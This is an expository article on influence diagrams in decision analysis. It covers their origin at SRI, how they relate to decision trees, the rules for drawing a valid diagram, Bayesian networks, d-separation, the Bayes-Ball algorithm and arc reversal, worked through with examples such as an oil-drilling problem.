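# Influence diagrams: from decision analysis to the study of incentives in AI systems

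## Decision trees and the origin of the influence diagram

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. It shows what the decision-maker chooses, what she knows when she chooses, what is uncertain, and what she wants to maximise. Boxes stand for decisions, circles stand for uncertain quantities, and arrows join them. Tables supply the probabilities and values. Analysts at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in Menlo Park, California, devised influence diagrams in the mid-1970s for clients with large decisions to make. Since 2019, researchers in artificial intelligence have used a causal version to work out what an artificial agent gains by learning about or influencing the things around it.

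SRI's analysts already used decision trees to draw decision problems, but the trees worked well only for small problems. The influence diagram began as a way to fix this limitation, which a few ideas from decision theory are needed to explain.

### Belief, value and expected utility

Decision analysts treat a probability as a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a particular person, given her information, expects something to be true. They can therefore speak of the probability of oil under a given field, although the oil is either there or not and nobody can repeat the experiment. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, in a chapter of Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), recommend eliciting an expert's probability with a spinning disk that has a red sector, a blue sector and a fixed pointer. The expert chooses between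 a bet on the event and a bet that the disk will stop with the pointer in the red. The interviewer widens or narrows the red sector until the expert has no preference between the bets, and the red share of the disk is then her probability. The disk is little use below 0.1 and above 0.9, because people cannot tell one thin sector from another. The quantity being assessed must also be definite enough that a clairvoyant could give its value without asking what the question meant. "The price of wheat" fails that test, since the clairvoyant would have to ask which wheat, on which exchange and on what day.

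A conditional probability, written P(A | B), is the probability of A for someone who has learned B. It equals P(A and B) / P(B). Since P(A and B) also equals P(B | A) × P(A), anyone who has the probabilities in one direction can work out the other:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

This is Bayes' rule. Decision analysts use it often because experts tend to know how causes produce evidence, but decision-makers need to infer the cause from the evidence they have.

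A utility is a number for how much the decision-maker wants an outcome. Money often serves, as long as the sums are small beside her wealth. Someone who would refuse an even bet with her house as the stake needs a scale on which the loss weighs more than the gain. The expected utility of an option *a* is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes *o*, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

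EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The rule is to take the option with the highest expected utility. Ronald Howard, a Stanford professor, works through an example in "The Used Car Buyer", another chapter of the same volume. Joe can pay $1,000 for a car that usually sells for $1,100. He then overhears that a fifth of these cars are lemons, which need $200 of repairs, while the rest need only $40. Buying therefore gains him $60 with probability 0.8 and loses him $100 with probability 0.2, an expected value of 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 100 = $28. Not buying gains him nothing, so he should buy if he cares only about how much money he makes on average. Howard insists that buying would still have been a good decision if the car turned out to be a lemon, because a decision is good if it follows logically from what the person knew at the time, while its outcome depends on chance.

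### A tree for the drilling problem

A decision tree shows this reasoning as a branching drawing, read from left to right in the order things happen. A square marks each decision and has one branch for each option, while a circle marks each chance event and has one branch for each outcome, labelled with its probability. Each path from the root to a tip is one complete scenario, with its utility written at the tip.

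*From the Guest Editor* (Horvitz, 2005) traces decision trees back at least to the time of Blaise Pascal, in the seventeenth century. *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams* (Shenoy, 2009) traces them to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on games. To solve a tree, one starts at the tips and works back. Each circle gets the probability-weighted average of its branches' values, and each square gets the value of its best branch. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa called this procedure "averaging out and folding back".

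In an invented example, a company must decide whether to drill a site for oil. Oil is present with probability 0.4. Drilling earns 100 if there is oil and loses 50 if there is none, and not drilling earns 0. Before it decides, the company receives a free seismic report, which is positive with probability 0.8 if there is oil and 0.3 if there is none. The company wants to maximize its expected earnings, so earnings can serve as utilities.

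The tree for this problem begins with a circle for the report, because the company sees the report first. Each of the two branches leads to a square, where the company drills or does not, and each "drill" branch leads on to a circle for the oil. That makes six tips:

| Report | Choice | Oil | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (0.5) | Drill | Present (0.64) | 100 |
| Positive (0.5) | Drill | Absent (0.36) | −50 |
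| Positive (0.5) | Do not drill | | 0 |
| Negative (0.5) | Drill | Present (0.16) | 100 |
| Negative (0.5) | Drill | Absent (0.84) | −50 |
| Negative (0.5) | Do not drill | | 0 |

None of the probabilities in the table appeared in the statement of the problem. The problem gave the probability of each report depending on whether there is oil, but the tree uses the probability of each report and the probability of oil given that report. Before comparing any options, the analyst must therefore calculate the probability of a positive report, 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5, and then the probability of oil after a positive report, 0.4 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.64, and after a negative one, 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.16.

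### Why large trees fail

This extra step takes a minute with one report and one oil field, but it is harder in general. Howard and Matheson point out that the joint probability of three quantities can be written as a chain of conditional probabilities in six different orders, and that for *n* quantities there are *n*! orders (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1). All are logically equivalent, but an expert may find one order easy and another nearly impossible. A decision tree follows the order in which the decision-maker observes things, which is rarely the order in which people find it natural to think. Analysts therefore drew a second tree, "nature's tree", in the expert's order and then used Bayes' rule to convert it to the decision tree's order, a chore known as "flipping the tree".

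Size is the more obvious problem. If a problem has *n* uncertain quantities with two possible values each, the tree has 2ⁿ paths, even without any decisions. Ten such quantities give 1,024 paths, twenty give about a million, and fifty, the number at which Shenoy calls a tree computationally infeasible, give about 1.1 quadrillion. Even Joe's purchase of a used car needs a large tree. Howard lets him consider a guarantee and four plans for having a mechanic test the car, including no test. The full tree has 60 tips, and Howard keeps his drawing manageable by reusing values he has already worked out for other branches.

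Much of that bulk is repetition caused by independence. Two quantities are independent, given what someone already knows, if learning one would not change her probabilities for the other. Describing fifty yes-or-no quantities takes 2⁵⁰ − 1 separate probabilities if there is no independence among them, but only fifty if they are all independent of each other. The tree has 2⁵⁰ paths in both cases.

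Shenoy's medical example shows how a decision tree can obscure conditional independence. A disease causes a pathological state, which in turn causes a symptom. The doctor sees only the symptom before she decides whether to treat. Once it is known whether the patient has the pathological state, the symptom gives no further information about the disease. The only trace of this in the finished tree is that the probability of disease given the pathological state, 0.3721, appears in four separate places, with and without the symptom and with and without treatment. A reader has to notice that the four numbers agree and guess that there is a reason. An analyst who notices can merge the repeated branches, which decision analysts call coalescence, but only if she drew the pathological state before the disease. The problem allows either order, and the branches do not merge if the disease comes first.

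### From the Persian Gulf to a technical report

Howard set up a Decision Analysis Group at SRI in 1966, according to a *Brief Biography* of him from INFORMS, the professional association for operations research. By the early 1970s the group was studying how intelligence services should divide their effort. Howard, Matheson and colleagues (2006), in *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, place the first use of influence diagrams in 1973, in a model of political conflicts in the Persian Gulf. SRI wanted to measure the value of the information that the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, was collecting. Events in the region could unfold in too many ways for a conventional tree. The analysts first saw the diagram as a way to produce smaller, coalesced trees, so that experts would have fewer probabilities to assess. They found only through using it that it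 also helped analysts, experts and policy makers understand one another.

Dated evidence of the name comes from the following year. SRI had a $155,000 contract with the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), effective from 1 June 1974. James Matheson was the principal investigator and Allen Miller the project scientist. *Software Development for Decision Analysis* (Miller, 1974) reports to the agency on the first months of work. SRI had two tasks, to move its decision-tree program onto other computers and to draw up a "decision morphology", a catalogue of the parts of a decision analysis, as the basis for a set of computer aids. A review of more than fifty past SRI projects had shown that analysts found structuring problems and evaluating complex models the hardest parts of the job.

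Miller describes coalescence as the key to large problems. His example is a Markov process, a system whose next state depends only on its present one. Such a process is fairly easy to analyse, but without coalescence its tree would be infinitely large. He also mentions research on dependence, which had found 18 ways in which three uncertain quantities can relate to one another. He refers DARPA to his internal memorandum of October 1974, "Coalescence and Influence Diagrams", for the graphical techniques that exploit coalescence. The memorandum's title is the only place in his account where the diagram's name appears.

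That title fits what the participants recalled in 2006 about the diagram's original purpose. Their date of 1973 is less well supported, since it rests on memory three decades later and on a 1974 SRI report by North, Miller and Braunstein, *Decision Analysis of Intelligence Resource Allocation*, which they list in the comment's references.

The DARPA work led to a 1976 report by Miller, Merkhofer, Howard, Matheson and Rice, *Development of Automated Aids for Decision Analysis*. In *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, Shachter credits this report and Howard and Matheson's later paper with the first full description of how to factor a joint probability distribution along the arrows of a graph. He notes that people usually trace the idea itself to Wright in 1921 and Good in 1961.

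Researchers at SRI kept using decision trees after the 1976 report, including two of the five people who wrote it. *Decision Structuring Aid* (Merkhofer, Miller and colleagues, 1977) describes the design of a computer program, built around decision trees, to help naval commanders set out their decisions. The program looked for the place in the tree where more detail was most likely to change the choice, then gave a staff officer a question to ask the commander, such as whether any event could increase the number of aircraft lost in an air strike. If the commander named one and it passed a test of relevance, it was added to the tree as a new set of branches.

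Howard and Matheson wrote the best-known account, "Influence Diagrams", in 1981. They stress that people with different knowledge can fill in one diagram together. At the level of relation, someone states only that one quantity depends on others, for example that income depends on age and education, and education on age. At the level of function, someone gives the conditional probabilities. At the level of number, someone gives the unconditional probabilities, such as the distribution of age. An executive who knows that sales depend somehow on price can draw that arrow and leave the probabilities to others. In 1981 the diagram was chiefly a language for stating problems, and analysts still converted it into a tree to find the best choice. Shenoy credits Scott Olmsted and Ross Shachter with the first methods for solving a diagram directly.

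The paper appeared in the second volume of Howard and Matheson's *Readings* in 1984, but no journal had published it, and people who wanted the original had to find a technical report. Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, had it printed in the journal *Decision Analysis* in September 2005, when he was guest editor, as Howard and Matheson (2005), *Influence Diagrams*. In *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, printed alongside it, Howard and Matheson (2005) dated the invention to the mid-1970s and recalled how a single diagram had replaced the awkward use of both decision trees and nature's trees. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams: Historical and Personal Perspectives*, thought the influence diagram had had only a mild effect on research into automated reasoning.

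The question of credit came up in 2006, in a comment on the retrospective by Howard, Matheson, Merkhofer, Miller and North. Warner North had worked on the intelligence studies but was not an author of the 1976 report. The order of names on that report also varies, with Howard and Matheson first in the retrospective's references and Miller first in the comment's. According to INFORMS's biography of Howard, he and Matheson introduced the diagram in 1981, which is hard to reconcile with a memorandum Miller wrote in 1974.

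## Nodes, arrows and the rules for a valid diagram

The symbols in an influence diagram need exact meanings if both an executive and a computer are to work from it. The three kinds of node are chance, decision and utility nodes. Chance nodes, drawn as circles or ovals, represent uncertain quantities that the decision-maker does not choose. Decision nodes, drawn as squares or rectangles, represent her choices. A utility node represents what she wants to maximise. Shachter draws it as a rounded rectangle, while Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy (2011) use a diamond in *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*. Some analysts also use a double oval for a chance node whose value follows exactly from those of other nodes, as profit follows from revenue and cost.

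A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. An arrow's meaning depends on the type of node it points to. An arrow into a chance node means that the probabilities for that quantity may vary with the parent's value. An arrow into a utility node means that the utility is a function of the parent's value. An arrow into a decision node means that the decision-maker knows the parent's value when she chooses. This last kind of arrow is called an information link and needs no numbers. Shachter warns against reading information links as a list of what the decision "depends upon", because a good choice depends on everything in the diagram, including the quantities she cannot see.

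### The drilling problem as a diagram

The drilling company's problem needs four nodes and four arrows. One arrow runs from Oil to Report, because a positive report is more likely where there is oil. Another runs from Report to Drill, because the company reads the report before it decides. The last two run to Earnings, one from Oil and one from Drill.

| Node | Kind | Parents | What the analyst fills in |
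|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | Chance | None | Present 0.4, absent 0.6 |
| Report | Chance | Oil | Positive with probability 0.8 if oil is present, 0.3 if absent |
| Drill | Decision | Report | The options: drill or do not drill |
| Earnings | Utility | Oil, Drill | 100 for drilling with oil, −50 for drilling without, 0 for not drilling |

Every number here is given in the problem, so the analyst can skip the calculations that the tree required. She can draw the arrow from Oil to Report, which is the direction in which a geologist thinks, and use a separate arrow to show what the company sees. Drill has no probabilities because the company has not yet worked out its policy, which in this case is one choice for a positive report and one for a negative report.

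### What a missing arrow claims

Two of the six pairs of nodes in the drilling diagram have no arrow between them. The analyst leaves out an arrow between Oil and Drill to claim that the company cannot know whether there is oil before it chooses, and that drilling does not change whether the oil is there. She leaves out an arrow between Report and Earnings to claim that the report affects earnings only through the company's choice.

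She commits herself to much less when she draws an arrow. Howard and Matheson point out that a diagram of two chance nodes with an arrow from *x* to *y* contains no assertion about how they are related, since their joint probability can be written in either order. The arrow allows *y* to depend on *x*, but the probabilities for *y* may be the same for every value of *x*. Shachter's example is a contest in which two coin spins determine who gets a prize, with an arrow from each spin to the prize. If both coins are fair and a player wins when they match, seeing one coin leaves the chance of winning at one half. The arrows are still correct, since the two coins together determine who wins.

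A missing arrow rules out a dependence, whatever numbers anyone supplies later. If the nodes are listed so that every arrow points forward, then each chance node is independent of all the other nodes before it in the list, given the values of its parents.

Analysts make these claims at the level of relation, the least numerical of Howard and Matheson's three levels, and careful work on the numbers may not correct an error made there. Howard and Matheson use the example of a chemical that may cause cancer, which someone must ban, restrict or permit. At the level of relation, the cost of cancer depends on that decision, people's exposure to the chemical and how carcinogenic it is. Economic value depends on the decision alone. At the level of function, an expert estimates the cancer cost for each of the 27 combinations of three decisions, three degrees of exposure and three degrees of carcinogenic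 activity.

The diagram has no arrow from carcinogenic activity to economic value. Howard and Matheson note that this could be wrong for a chemical whose usefulness comes from a chemical activity closely related to its power to cause cancer. Refining the 27 cost estimates would not correct this error.

### The bidders' missing arrow

Shachter describes a case in which a missing dependence cost companies money. For many years the accepted model of contract bidding was Friedman's, published in 1956. Its mathematics contained the assumption that a company that knows its own bid can learn nothing more about the contract's value from its competitors' bids. In a graph of the model, no arrow joins those bids to the value. Three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, found the mistake in 1971 by analysing the bidding for oil leases on the Gulf Coast, where companies had overpaid by many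 millions of dollars.

In the corrected graph, arrows run from the value of the contract to both the company's bid and its competitors' bids. All the bidders are estimating the same oil, so each bid is evidence about how much there is. Suppose a tract is worth 100 and three companies estimate its value at 80, 100 and 120. The estimates are right on average, but if each company bids 90% of its estimate, the one that estimated 120 wins with a bid of 108 and loses 8. The highest bidder tends to be the one who has overestimated the prize, which economists call the winner's curse. *On Competitive Bidding* develops a mathematical model to test the engineers' hypothesis and finds that it holds much more generally than they had proposed.

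Looking back with the help of graphs, Shachter finds it disturbing that nobody noticed the error for so long. But he drew his graphs after others had found the mistake. A graph makes it easy to see that two nodes have no arrow between them, but someone still has to ask whether they should. In a 1966 paper that he and Matheson reprinted in their *Readings*, Howard himself assumed, in an explicit equation, that a company's cost of carrying out a contract was independent of its competitors' lowest bid. This is reasonable if each company's costs depend on its own circumstances, but not if all the companies are guessing at the cost of the same difficult job.

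### The rules

A valid diagram has no cycles, so following the arrows from a node never leads back to it. In Shachter's medical example, a patient may have herpes encephalitis, an infection of the brain. She decides whether to have a biopsy and then whether to take vidarabine, a drug with serious side effects. Her treatment affects her recovery, so an arrow runs from the treatment to the recovery. An information link from the recovery back to the treatment decision would complete a cycle. It would also be absurd, because she has to choose the treatment before she can know whether she recovers.

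All the decisions must belong to one decision-maker and come in a definite order. Howard and Matheson treat these as a single condition, that the diagram must imply a complete ordering of the decisions. Other people's choices appear as chance nodes. As Shachter points out, treatment is an uncertain quantity for a clinic deciding whether to offer a screening test, because the patient who takes the test will choose it. In the patient's own diagram, treatment is a decision. Diagrams in which several people each have decision nodes came later and need a different theory.

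*Influence Diagrams*, an appendix to the *Handbook of Decision Analysis*, bans loops and also requires the decision-maker to have a single measure of value. An analyst may still draw several utility nodes, such as one for the cost of a test and one for the revenue from a well, as long as the total value is their sum.

The final rule is no forgetting, which means that at each decision the decision-maker remembers her earlier choices and everything she knew when she made them. Strictly, every decision node and all its parents should therefore have arrows into every later decision node. Analysts usually leave most of these arrows out to avoid clutter, and readers have to infer them. For example, the patient knows whether she had a biopsy when she decides about the drug, even if the diagram has no arrow showing this. Leaving out any other arrow adds an assumption to the model. No forgetting is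 a strong assumption for an organisation that loses records or divides its decisions among people who do not talk to each other, and limited-memory diagrams drop it.

### Two common misreadings

In an influence diagram, the decision-maker observes only the nodes with arrows that go directly into the decision. In the drilling diagram, a path runs from Oil through Report to Drill, but the company learns about the oil last, if at all. People new to influence diagrams often mistake them for flow charts, in which arrows lead from one step to the next.

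Daniel Owen, an analyst at SRI, gave another contrast in a 1978 talk, which Howard and Matheson reprinted. His example was a client deciding how much to expand a factory. A flow diagram of the business would include market size, which affects how many units the client sells. Owen's influence diagram had no node for market size because the client was already certain of it, and learning it would not have reduced his uncertainty about anything else.

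The other misreading is that every arrow stands for a cause. Owen's diagram had an arrow from a competitor's unit cost to the client's unit cost at the new plant. The competitor's cost would not cause the client's, but it was good evidence of what the client should expect, because the competitor might already be running a plant of similar design. The word "influence" encourages the mistake. According to *Influence Diagrams*, Howard came to prefer "relevance", because an arrow between two uncertain events means that knowledge of one is relevant to knowledge of the other. Arrows out of a decision node do have a causal reading, since the point of choosing is to affect something. The causal version of the diagram extends that reading to the arrows between chance nodes.

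### When one choice removes another

An ordinary influence diagram has the same nodes in the same order whatever happens. Jensen and Nielsen (2011) explain in *Probabilistic Decision Graphs for Optimization under Uncertainty* that this limits it to what they call symmetric decision problems, which led researchers to invent other notations.

Bielza and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an electricity company that can build an advanced nuclear reactor, a conventional one or none. The company can first pay $1 billion to test the advanced reactor's components, and the result will be bad, good or excellent. If it is bad, the regulator will not license the advanced design. The company's options and the uncertainties it faces therefore depend on earlier choices and results. There is a test result only if the company orders the test, a bad result rules out the advanced reactor, and a conventional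 reactor can succeed or fail only if the company builds one.

A decision tree handles this well because each branch can continue in its own way. The reactor tree has 21 paths. To fit the problem into an ordinary influence diagram, the analyst has to add "no result" as a fourth test result and assign an enormous loss to building the advanced reactor after a bad result, so that no optimal policy includes it. Converting this diagram into a tree produces 144 paths, almost seven times as many as in the original tree. Half of them combine a test with no result, or a result with no test. Both methods lead to the same best policy, which is to run the test, build the advanced reactor if the result is excellent, and otherwise build the conventional one. The expected profit is $8.13 billion.

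One repair, described in *Structuring conditional relationships in influence diagrams* (Smith and colleagues, 1993), keeps the graph but replaces each full table with a small tree that covers only the cases that can occur. Covaliu and Oliver's sequential decision diagram instead adds a second graph, whose arrows show what comes next and under what condition. In the reactor problem, an arrow labelled "no test" goes directly from the test decision to the building decision. This second graph is compact, but it doesn't include the probabilities, so the analyst still needs an ordinary influence diagram as well.

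Another difficulty arises when the order of the decisions is not fixed. A doctor who suspects diabetes can request a blood test, a cheaper urine test, both in either order, or neither. An ordinary diagram needs one decision node for the first test and another for the second, each with every test as an option. Each decision also needs a results node that covers every possible result of every test. Bielza and colleagues consider this intractable for a problem with 20 possible tests. Jensen and Vomlelová's unconstrained influence diagram instead has one yes-or-no decision for each test and does not require the decisions to be in a fixed order. Solving it means finding the best order as well as the best choices, which is much harder than solving an ordinary diagram.

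Sequential influence diagrams combine these ideas. Solid arrows show order, dotted arrows show dependence, and a box surrounds any group of decisions whose order is open. Bielza and colleagues judge these diagrams the most efficient way to draw the diabetes problem, although an exact solution may still be infeasible when there are many tests. As of 2011, they knew of no commercial software for sequential or unconstrained diagrams.

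### Feedback and time

A diagram without cycles can still represent feedback if, as Shachter proposes, each node has a date. For example, the price of a good affects how much of it people buy, which in turn affects the price. With dated nodes, this month's price affects this month's sales, which affect next month's price, so the arrows never form a cycle. In principle, the ban on cycles loses nothing, since any joint probability distribution can be represented by a graph without them.

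In practice, following these rules can require many nodes. Bielza and colleagues describe IctNeo, a large influence diagram for treating jaundice in newborn babies at a public hospital in Madrid. The first 72 hours after birth are the most critical, and doctors need at least six hours between treatments to see the effect of each, so the modellers began with 12 identical treatment decisions in a row. But the doctors would not perform more than two exchange transfusions, which replace the baby's blood, and each had to come between sessions of phototherapy (treatment with light). Twelve identical decisions could not express these restrictions on the whole sequence, and for a baby who needed only one treatment, the later decisions had to be filled in with "do nothing".

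The modellers avoided this problem by asking how the doctors thought about treatment, which was in combinations, such as 12 hours of phototherapy, then a transfusion, then 12 more hours of phototherapy. With these combinations as the options, the diagram needed only five decisions, though the computer still had to apply some of the rules separately when solving it. *Structural, elicitation and computational issues faced when solving complex decision making problems* (2000) reports the same two obstacles, constraints on the sequence of decisions and the modelling of change over time, in building a medical decision support system.

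### Drawing diagrams with clients

Owen's 1978 talk describes how SRI's analysts built diagrams with decision makers, starting from the value and working backwards. The client with the factory wanted to maximise the present value of his business, so the analyst drew a node for cash flow in a future year and asked what the client would most like to know to reduce his uncertainty about it. The client might say that year's revenue. The analyst then asked whether anything else would help once he knew the revenue, and the client might add costs. Next, the analyst asked the same questions about revenue, and so on. Owen found that this kept the model balanced, because nobody could add too much detail to one part and neglect the rest.

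Adding nodes to such a diagram can change which arrows it needs. While it contains only cash flow, revenue and costs, it should have an arrow between revenue and costs, since low costs suggest that the factory sold little. Once the client adds the price and the number of units sold, these determine the revenue and that arrow is unnecessary. Owen also excluded nodes such as "market conditions", which have no definite values that anyone could assign probabilities to.

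In SRI's experience, when clients said that one quantity influenced another, the two were usually probabilistically dependent, and more so when clients called the influence strong. The diagram uses the same kind of arrow for strong and weak influences. Owen thought the lack of a mathematical measure of strength was the method's most serious deficiency, and he proposed such a measure in his doctoral thesis.

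Later practitioners also value the diagrams mainly for the conversations they make possible. Buede, a professional decision analyst, writes in *Influence Diagrams: A practitioner's perspective* that he finds them almost as critical as a laptop computer. He uses them to build models with clients, to keep track of which probabilities he still needs and to explain the results. Horvitz thinks they work best when they involve a decision-maker who is not an expert. Bielza and colleagues report that the doctors in Madrid were comfortable reasoning about the alternatives in the jaundice diagram, and that the work led to a drastic reduction in aggressive treatments. They attribute this mostly to building the model rather than solving it, but give no figures.

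These accounts all come from people who build or teach influence diagrams, and there are few of them. Bielza and colleagues found very few papers in which analysts described the problems they had in modelling a large decision. They also cite work by Pauker and Wong showing that influence diagrams had spread slowly in the medical literature, where decision trees remained dominant.

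## Bayesian networks: the same graph without decisions

An influence diagram that has only chance nodes is a Bayesian network. Removing Drill and Earnings from the drilling diagram leaves a Bayesian network made up of Oil, Report and the arrow between them. The company can no longer use the diagram to decide whether to drill, but it can still work out how much a positive report should raise the probability it assigns to oil. Shachter (1989), in *Evidence Absorption and Propagation Through Evidence Reversals*, treats Bayesian networks and influence diagrams with only chance nodes as exactly equivalent. Other authors call the same graph a belief network, a relevance diagram or a causal probabilistic network.

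Drill could also stay in the network if the company fixed its policy first, for example to drill only after a positive report. The value of Drill would then follow from the report, like any other quantity that depends on it. Finding the best policy requires further methods, but most of them build on the methods for networks without decisions.

### One table for each node

The numbers in a Bayesian network fit together in a simple way. List the nodes so that every arrow points forward, and write their joint probability as a chain:

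P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The missing arrows make this shorter. Since each node is independent of the earlier ones given its parents, the analyst can strike out of each condition everything that is not a parent:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | paᵢ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of node *i*'s parents, and Π is the product over all nodes. This is the factorisation of the joint distribution, and each factor is one node's conditional probability table.

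With two nodes the saving is nil, since the drilling network gives P(Oil) × P(Report | Oil) and any other method would need as many numbers. It shows in an example from Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*. The season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Either can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement may be slippery. The factorisation is

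P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

Four seasons and four yes-or-no quantities make 64 combinations, which require 63 separate probabilities if no independence is assumed. The five tables need only 3, 4, 4, 4 and 2 numbers, a total of 17. They are also easier to update. If the pavement gets a new non-slip surface, we can replace the last table and leave the others alone, and the result will still be a proper joint distribution.

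### Chains, forks and colliders

The independences encoded by a network's missing arrows imply further independences. In the sprinkler network, for example, we might ask whether rain and the sprinkler are independent given the season, and whether they are independent if we also know that the pavement is slippery. We can answer such questions with d-separation, which uses only the arrows and not the probabilities.

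Shachter has an example that contains all the cases. A woman visiting a friend starts to sneeze and worries that she is catching a cold. Then she notices scratches on the furniture. If the friend has a cat, the sneezing might come from her allergy to cats. The network has five nodes. Arrows run from Cat to Scratched Furniture and to Cat Allergy, and from both Cat Allergy and Cold to Sneezing. Only one path joins the scratches to the cold:

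Scratched Furniture ← Cat → Cat Allergy → Sneezing ← Cold

The path forms a fork at Cat, with arrows leading away on both sides. Finding scratches raises the probability that there is a cat, which raises the probability of an allergic reaction, so information passes through the fork. Observing the middle variable blocks the fork, so once she sees the cat, the scratches no longer change the probability of an allergic reaction.

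Cat Allergy is the middle of a chain, with one arrow in and one arrow out. A chain behaves like a fork. The cat makes sneezing more likely only through the allergy, so once she knows whether she is having an allergic reaction, knowing about the cat doesn't further help her predict whether she will sneeze.

Sneezing is a collider, a node where two arrows meet, and for colliders the rule is reversed. A cold and an allergic reaction are independent until she sneezes, after which evidence for one is evidence against the other. Suppose, for illustration, that each has probability 0.1 and that she sneezes exactly when she has at least one of them. Sneezing then has probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, and after a sneeze the probability of a cold is 0.1 / 0.19, or about 0.53. Now suppose that the scratches on the furniture raise the probability of an allergic reaction to 0.5. The probability of sneezing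 becomes 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the probability of a cold, given the sneeze, falls to 0.1 / 0.55, or about 0.18. The scratches lower the probability of a cold only because she has sneezed.

A collider also opens when someone observes one of its descendants. In Pearl's network, a person who knows the season learns nothing about the sprinkler from the rain. If she also knows that the pavement is slippery, she has indirect evidence that it is wet, and learning that it rained then makes the sprinkler a less likely explanation.

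The full definition follows from these cases. A set of observed nodes *Z* blocks a path if at least one of two things is true:

- the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle node is in *Z*;
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in *Z*.

*Z* d-separates two nodes if it blocks every path between them.

If *Z* d-separates two nodes, they are independent given *Z* whatever numbers are in the tables. Otherwise, some tables would make them dependent. Pearl notes that the criterion therefore finds exactly the independences that follow from the factorisation. It does not find those that come from a coincidence in the numbers, as with Shachter's two fair coins.

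The same reasoning shows which arrows an analyst could reverse without changing the model. Pearl cites a theorem he and Thomas Verma proved, that two graphs allow exactly the same distributions if they join the same pairs of nodes and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two parents have no arrow between them. A chain and a fork over the same three nodes can therefore represent the same distributions, but a collider represents different ones. An analyst cannot distinguish Oil → Report from Report → Oil using data alone, and needs another reason to prefer the first, such as knowing which causes which.

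### Bayes-Ball

An analyst with a particular question usually wants to know which parts of a large network she can ignore, not just whether two nodes are independent. Shachter's *Bayes-Ball* (1998) describes an algorithm that works this out for any query P(J | K), the probability of some nodes *J* given the values of observed nodes *K*. It finds the nodes that are irrelevant to *J* given *K*, the nodes whose probability tables might be needed to answer the query, and the observations in *K* that might be needed. These observations are called requisite, and they also matter for decisions.

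The algorithm sends an imaginary ball from each node in *J*, as if it had just arrived there from a child. The ball can travel along arrows in either direction, and its next move depends on the node and on the side from which it came:

| Node | Ball comes from a child | Ball comes from a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance node, not observed | Goes to all parents and all children | Goes to all children |
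| Observed node | Stops | Goes back to all parents |
| Unobserved node whose value its parents determine exactly | Goes to all parents | Goes to all children |

The rules for observed nodes reproduce d-separation. A ball that reaches an observed collider from one parent bounces up to the other parent, so the path is open. If the collider is unobserved but has an observed descendant, the ball rolls down to the descendant and comes back up. The last row covers variables that are fully determined by known ones, a case that ordinary d-separation misses. For example, if profit is revenue minus cost and both are known, profit is known too, even if it is not observed directly.

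Suppose the sneezing visitor asks how likely a cold is, having observed the sneeze, the scratches and an allergic rash that confirms the allergy. The ball starts at Cold and drops to Sneezing, which is observed, so it bounces back to Sneezing's parents. It stops at Cat Allergy because that node is also observed and the ball arrived from its child. The ball never reaches Cat or Scratched Furniture, so she needs only the tables for Cold and Sneezing and can ignore the scratches. Without the rash, the ball would pass through Cat Allergy to Cat and then to Scratched Furniture, and she would need all five tables and both of her observations.

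The ball never has to cross the same arrow twice in the same direction, so the running time is at worst proportional to the size of the graph. If most of a network is irrelevant to the question, the ball never visits most of it. Shachter reports that Microsoft's software for Bayesian networks was already using the algorithm before he published it. He also extends it to influence diagrams, where the fastest earlier method took time proportional to the number of decisions times the size of the graph.

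### Turning an arrow round

The drilling company has a table for the report given the oil but needs one for the oil given the report. It can get that table by arc reversal, which replaces an arrow from *x* to *y* with one from *y* to *x* without changing the joint distribution.

Before reversing an arrow from *x* to *y*, the analyst checks that it is the only directed path from *x* to *y*. If there were another path, such as one through *w*, the reversed arrow would create a cycle. When the condition fails, she can often meet it by reversing another arrow first.

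Next, each node inherits the other's parents. Let *A* be the parents that only *x* has, *B* the parents that both have, and *C* the parents other than *x* that only *y* has. After the reversal, *y* has the parents *A*, *B* and *C*, and *x* has those same parents plus *y*.

The new tables come from three calculations. The first multiplies the old tables together to get the joint probability of the two nodes:

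P(x, y | A, B, C) = P(x | A, B) × P(y | x, B, C)

This step also depends on the condition about paths. As Shachter points out in his proof, if there is no other directed path from *x* to *y*, none of the nodes in *C* can be a descendant of *x*, and so they can be left out of the first factor. The second calculation adds up over the values of *x* to get the new table for *y*:

P(y | A, B, C) = Σₓ P(x, y | A, B, C)

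The third divides one by the other, which is Bayes' rule:

P(x | y, A, B, C) = P(x, y | A, B, C) / P(y | A, B, C)

In the drilling problem, *x* is Oil and *y* is Report. Oil has no parents and Report has no parent but Oil, so *A*, *B* and *C* are empty and nothing is inherited. The other path out of Oil leads to Earnings and stops there, so the arrow is reversible. Multiplying the tables and adding across gives:

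| Report | Oil present | Oil absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Negative | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.50 |

The totals are the new table for Report, which now has no parents. Dividing each row by its total gives the new table for Oil. The probability of oil is 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64 after a positive report and 0.08 / 0.50 = 0.16 after a negative one.

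These are the numbers on the branches of the drilling tree, and Shachter describes arc reversal as exactly the same operation as flipping a probability tree. In the diagram, though, the analyst changes only two tables and one arrow, and the table for Earnings stays the same.

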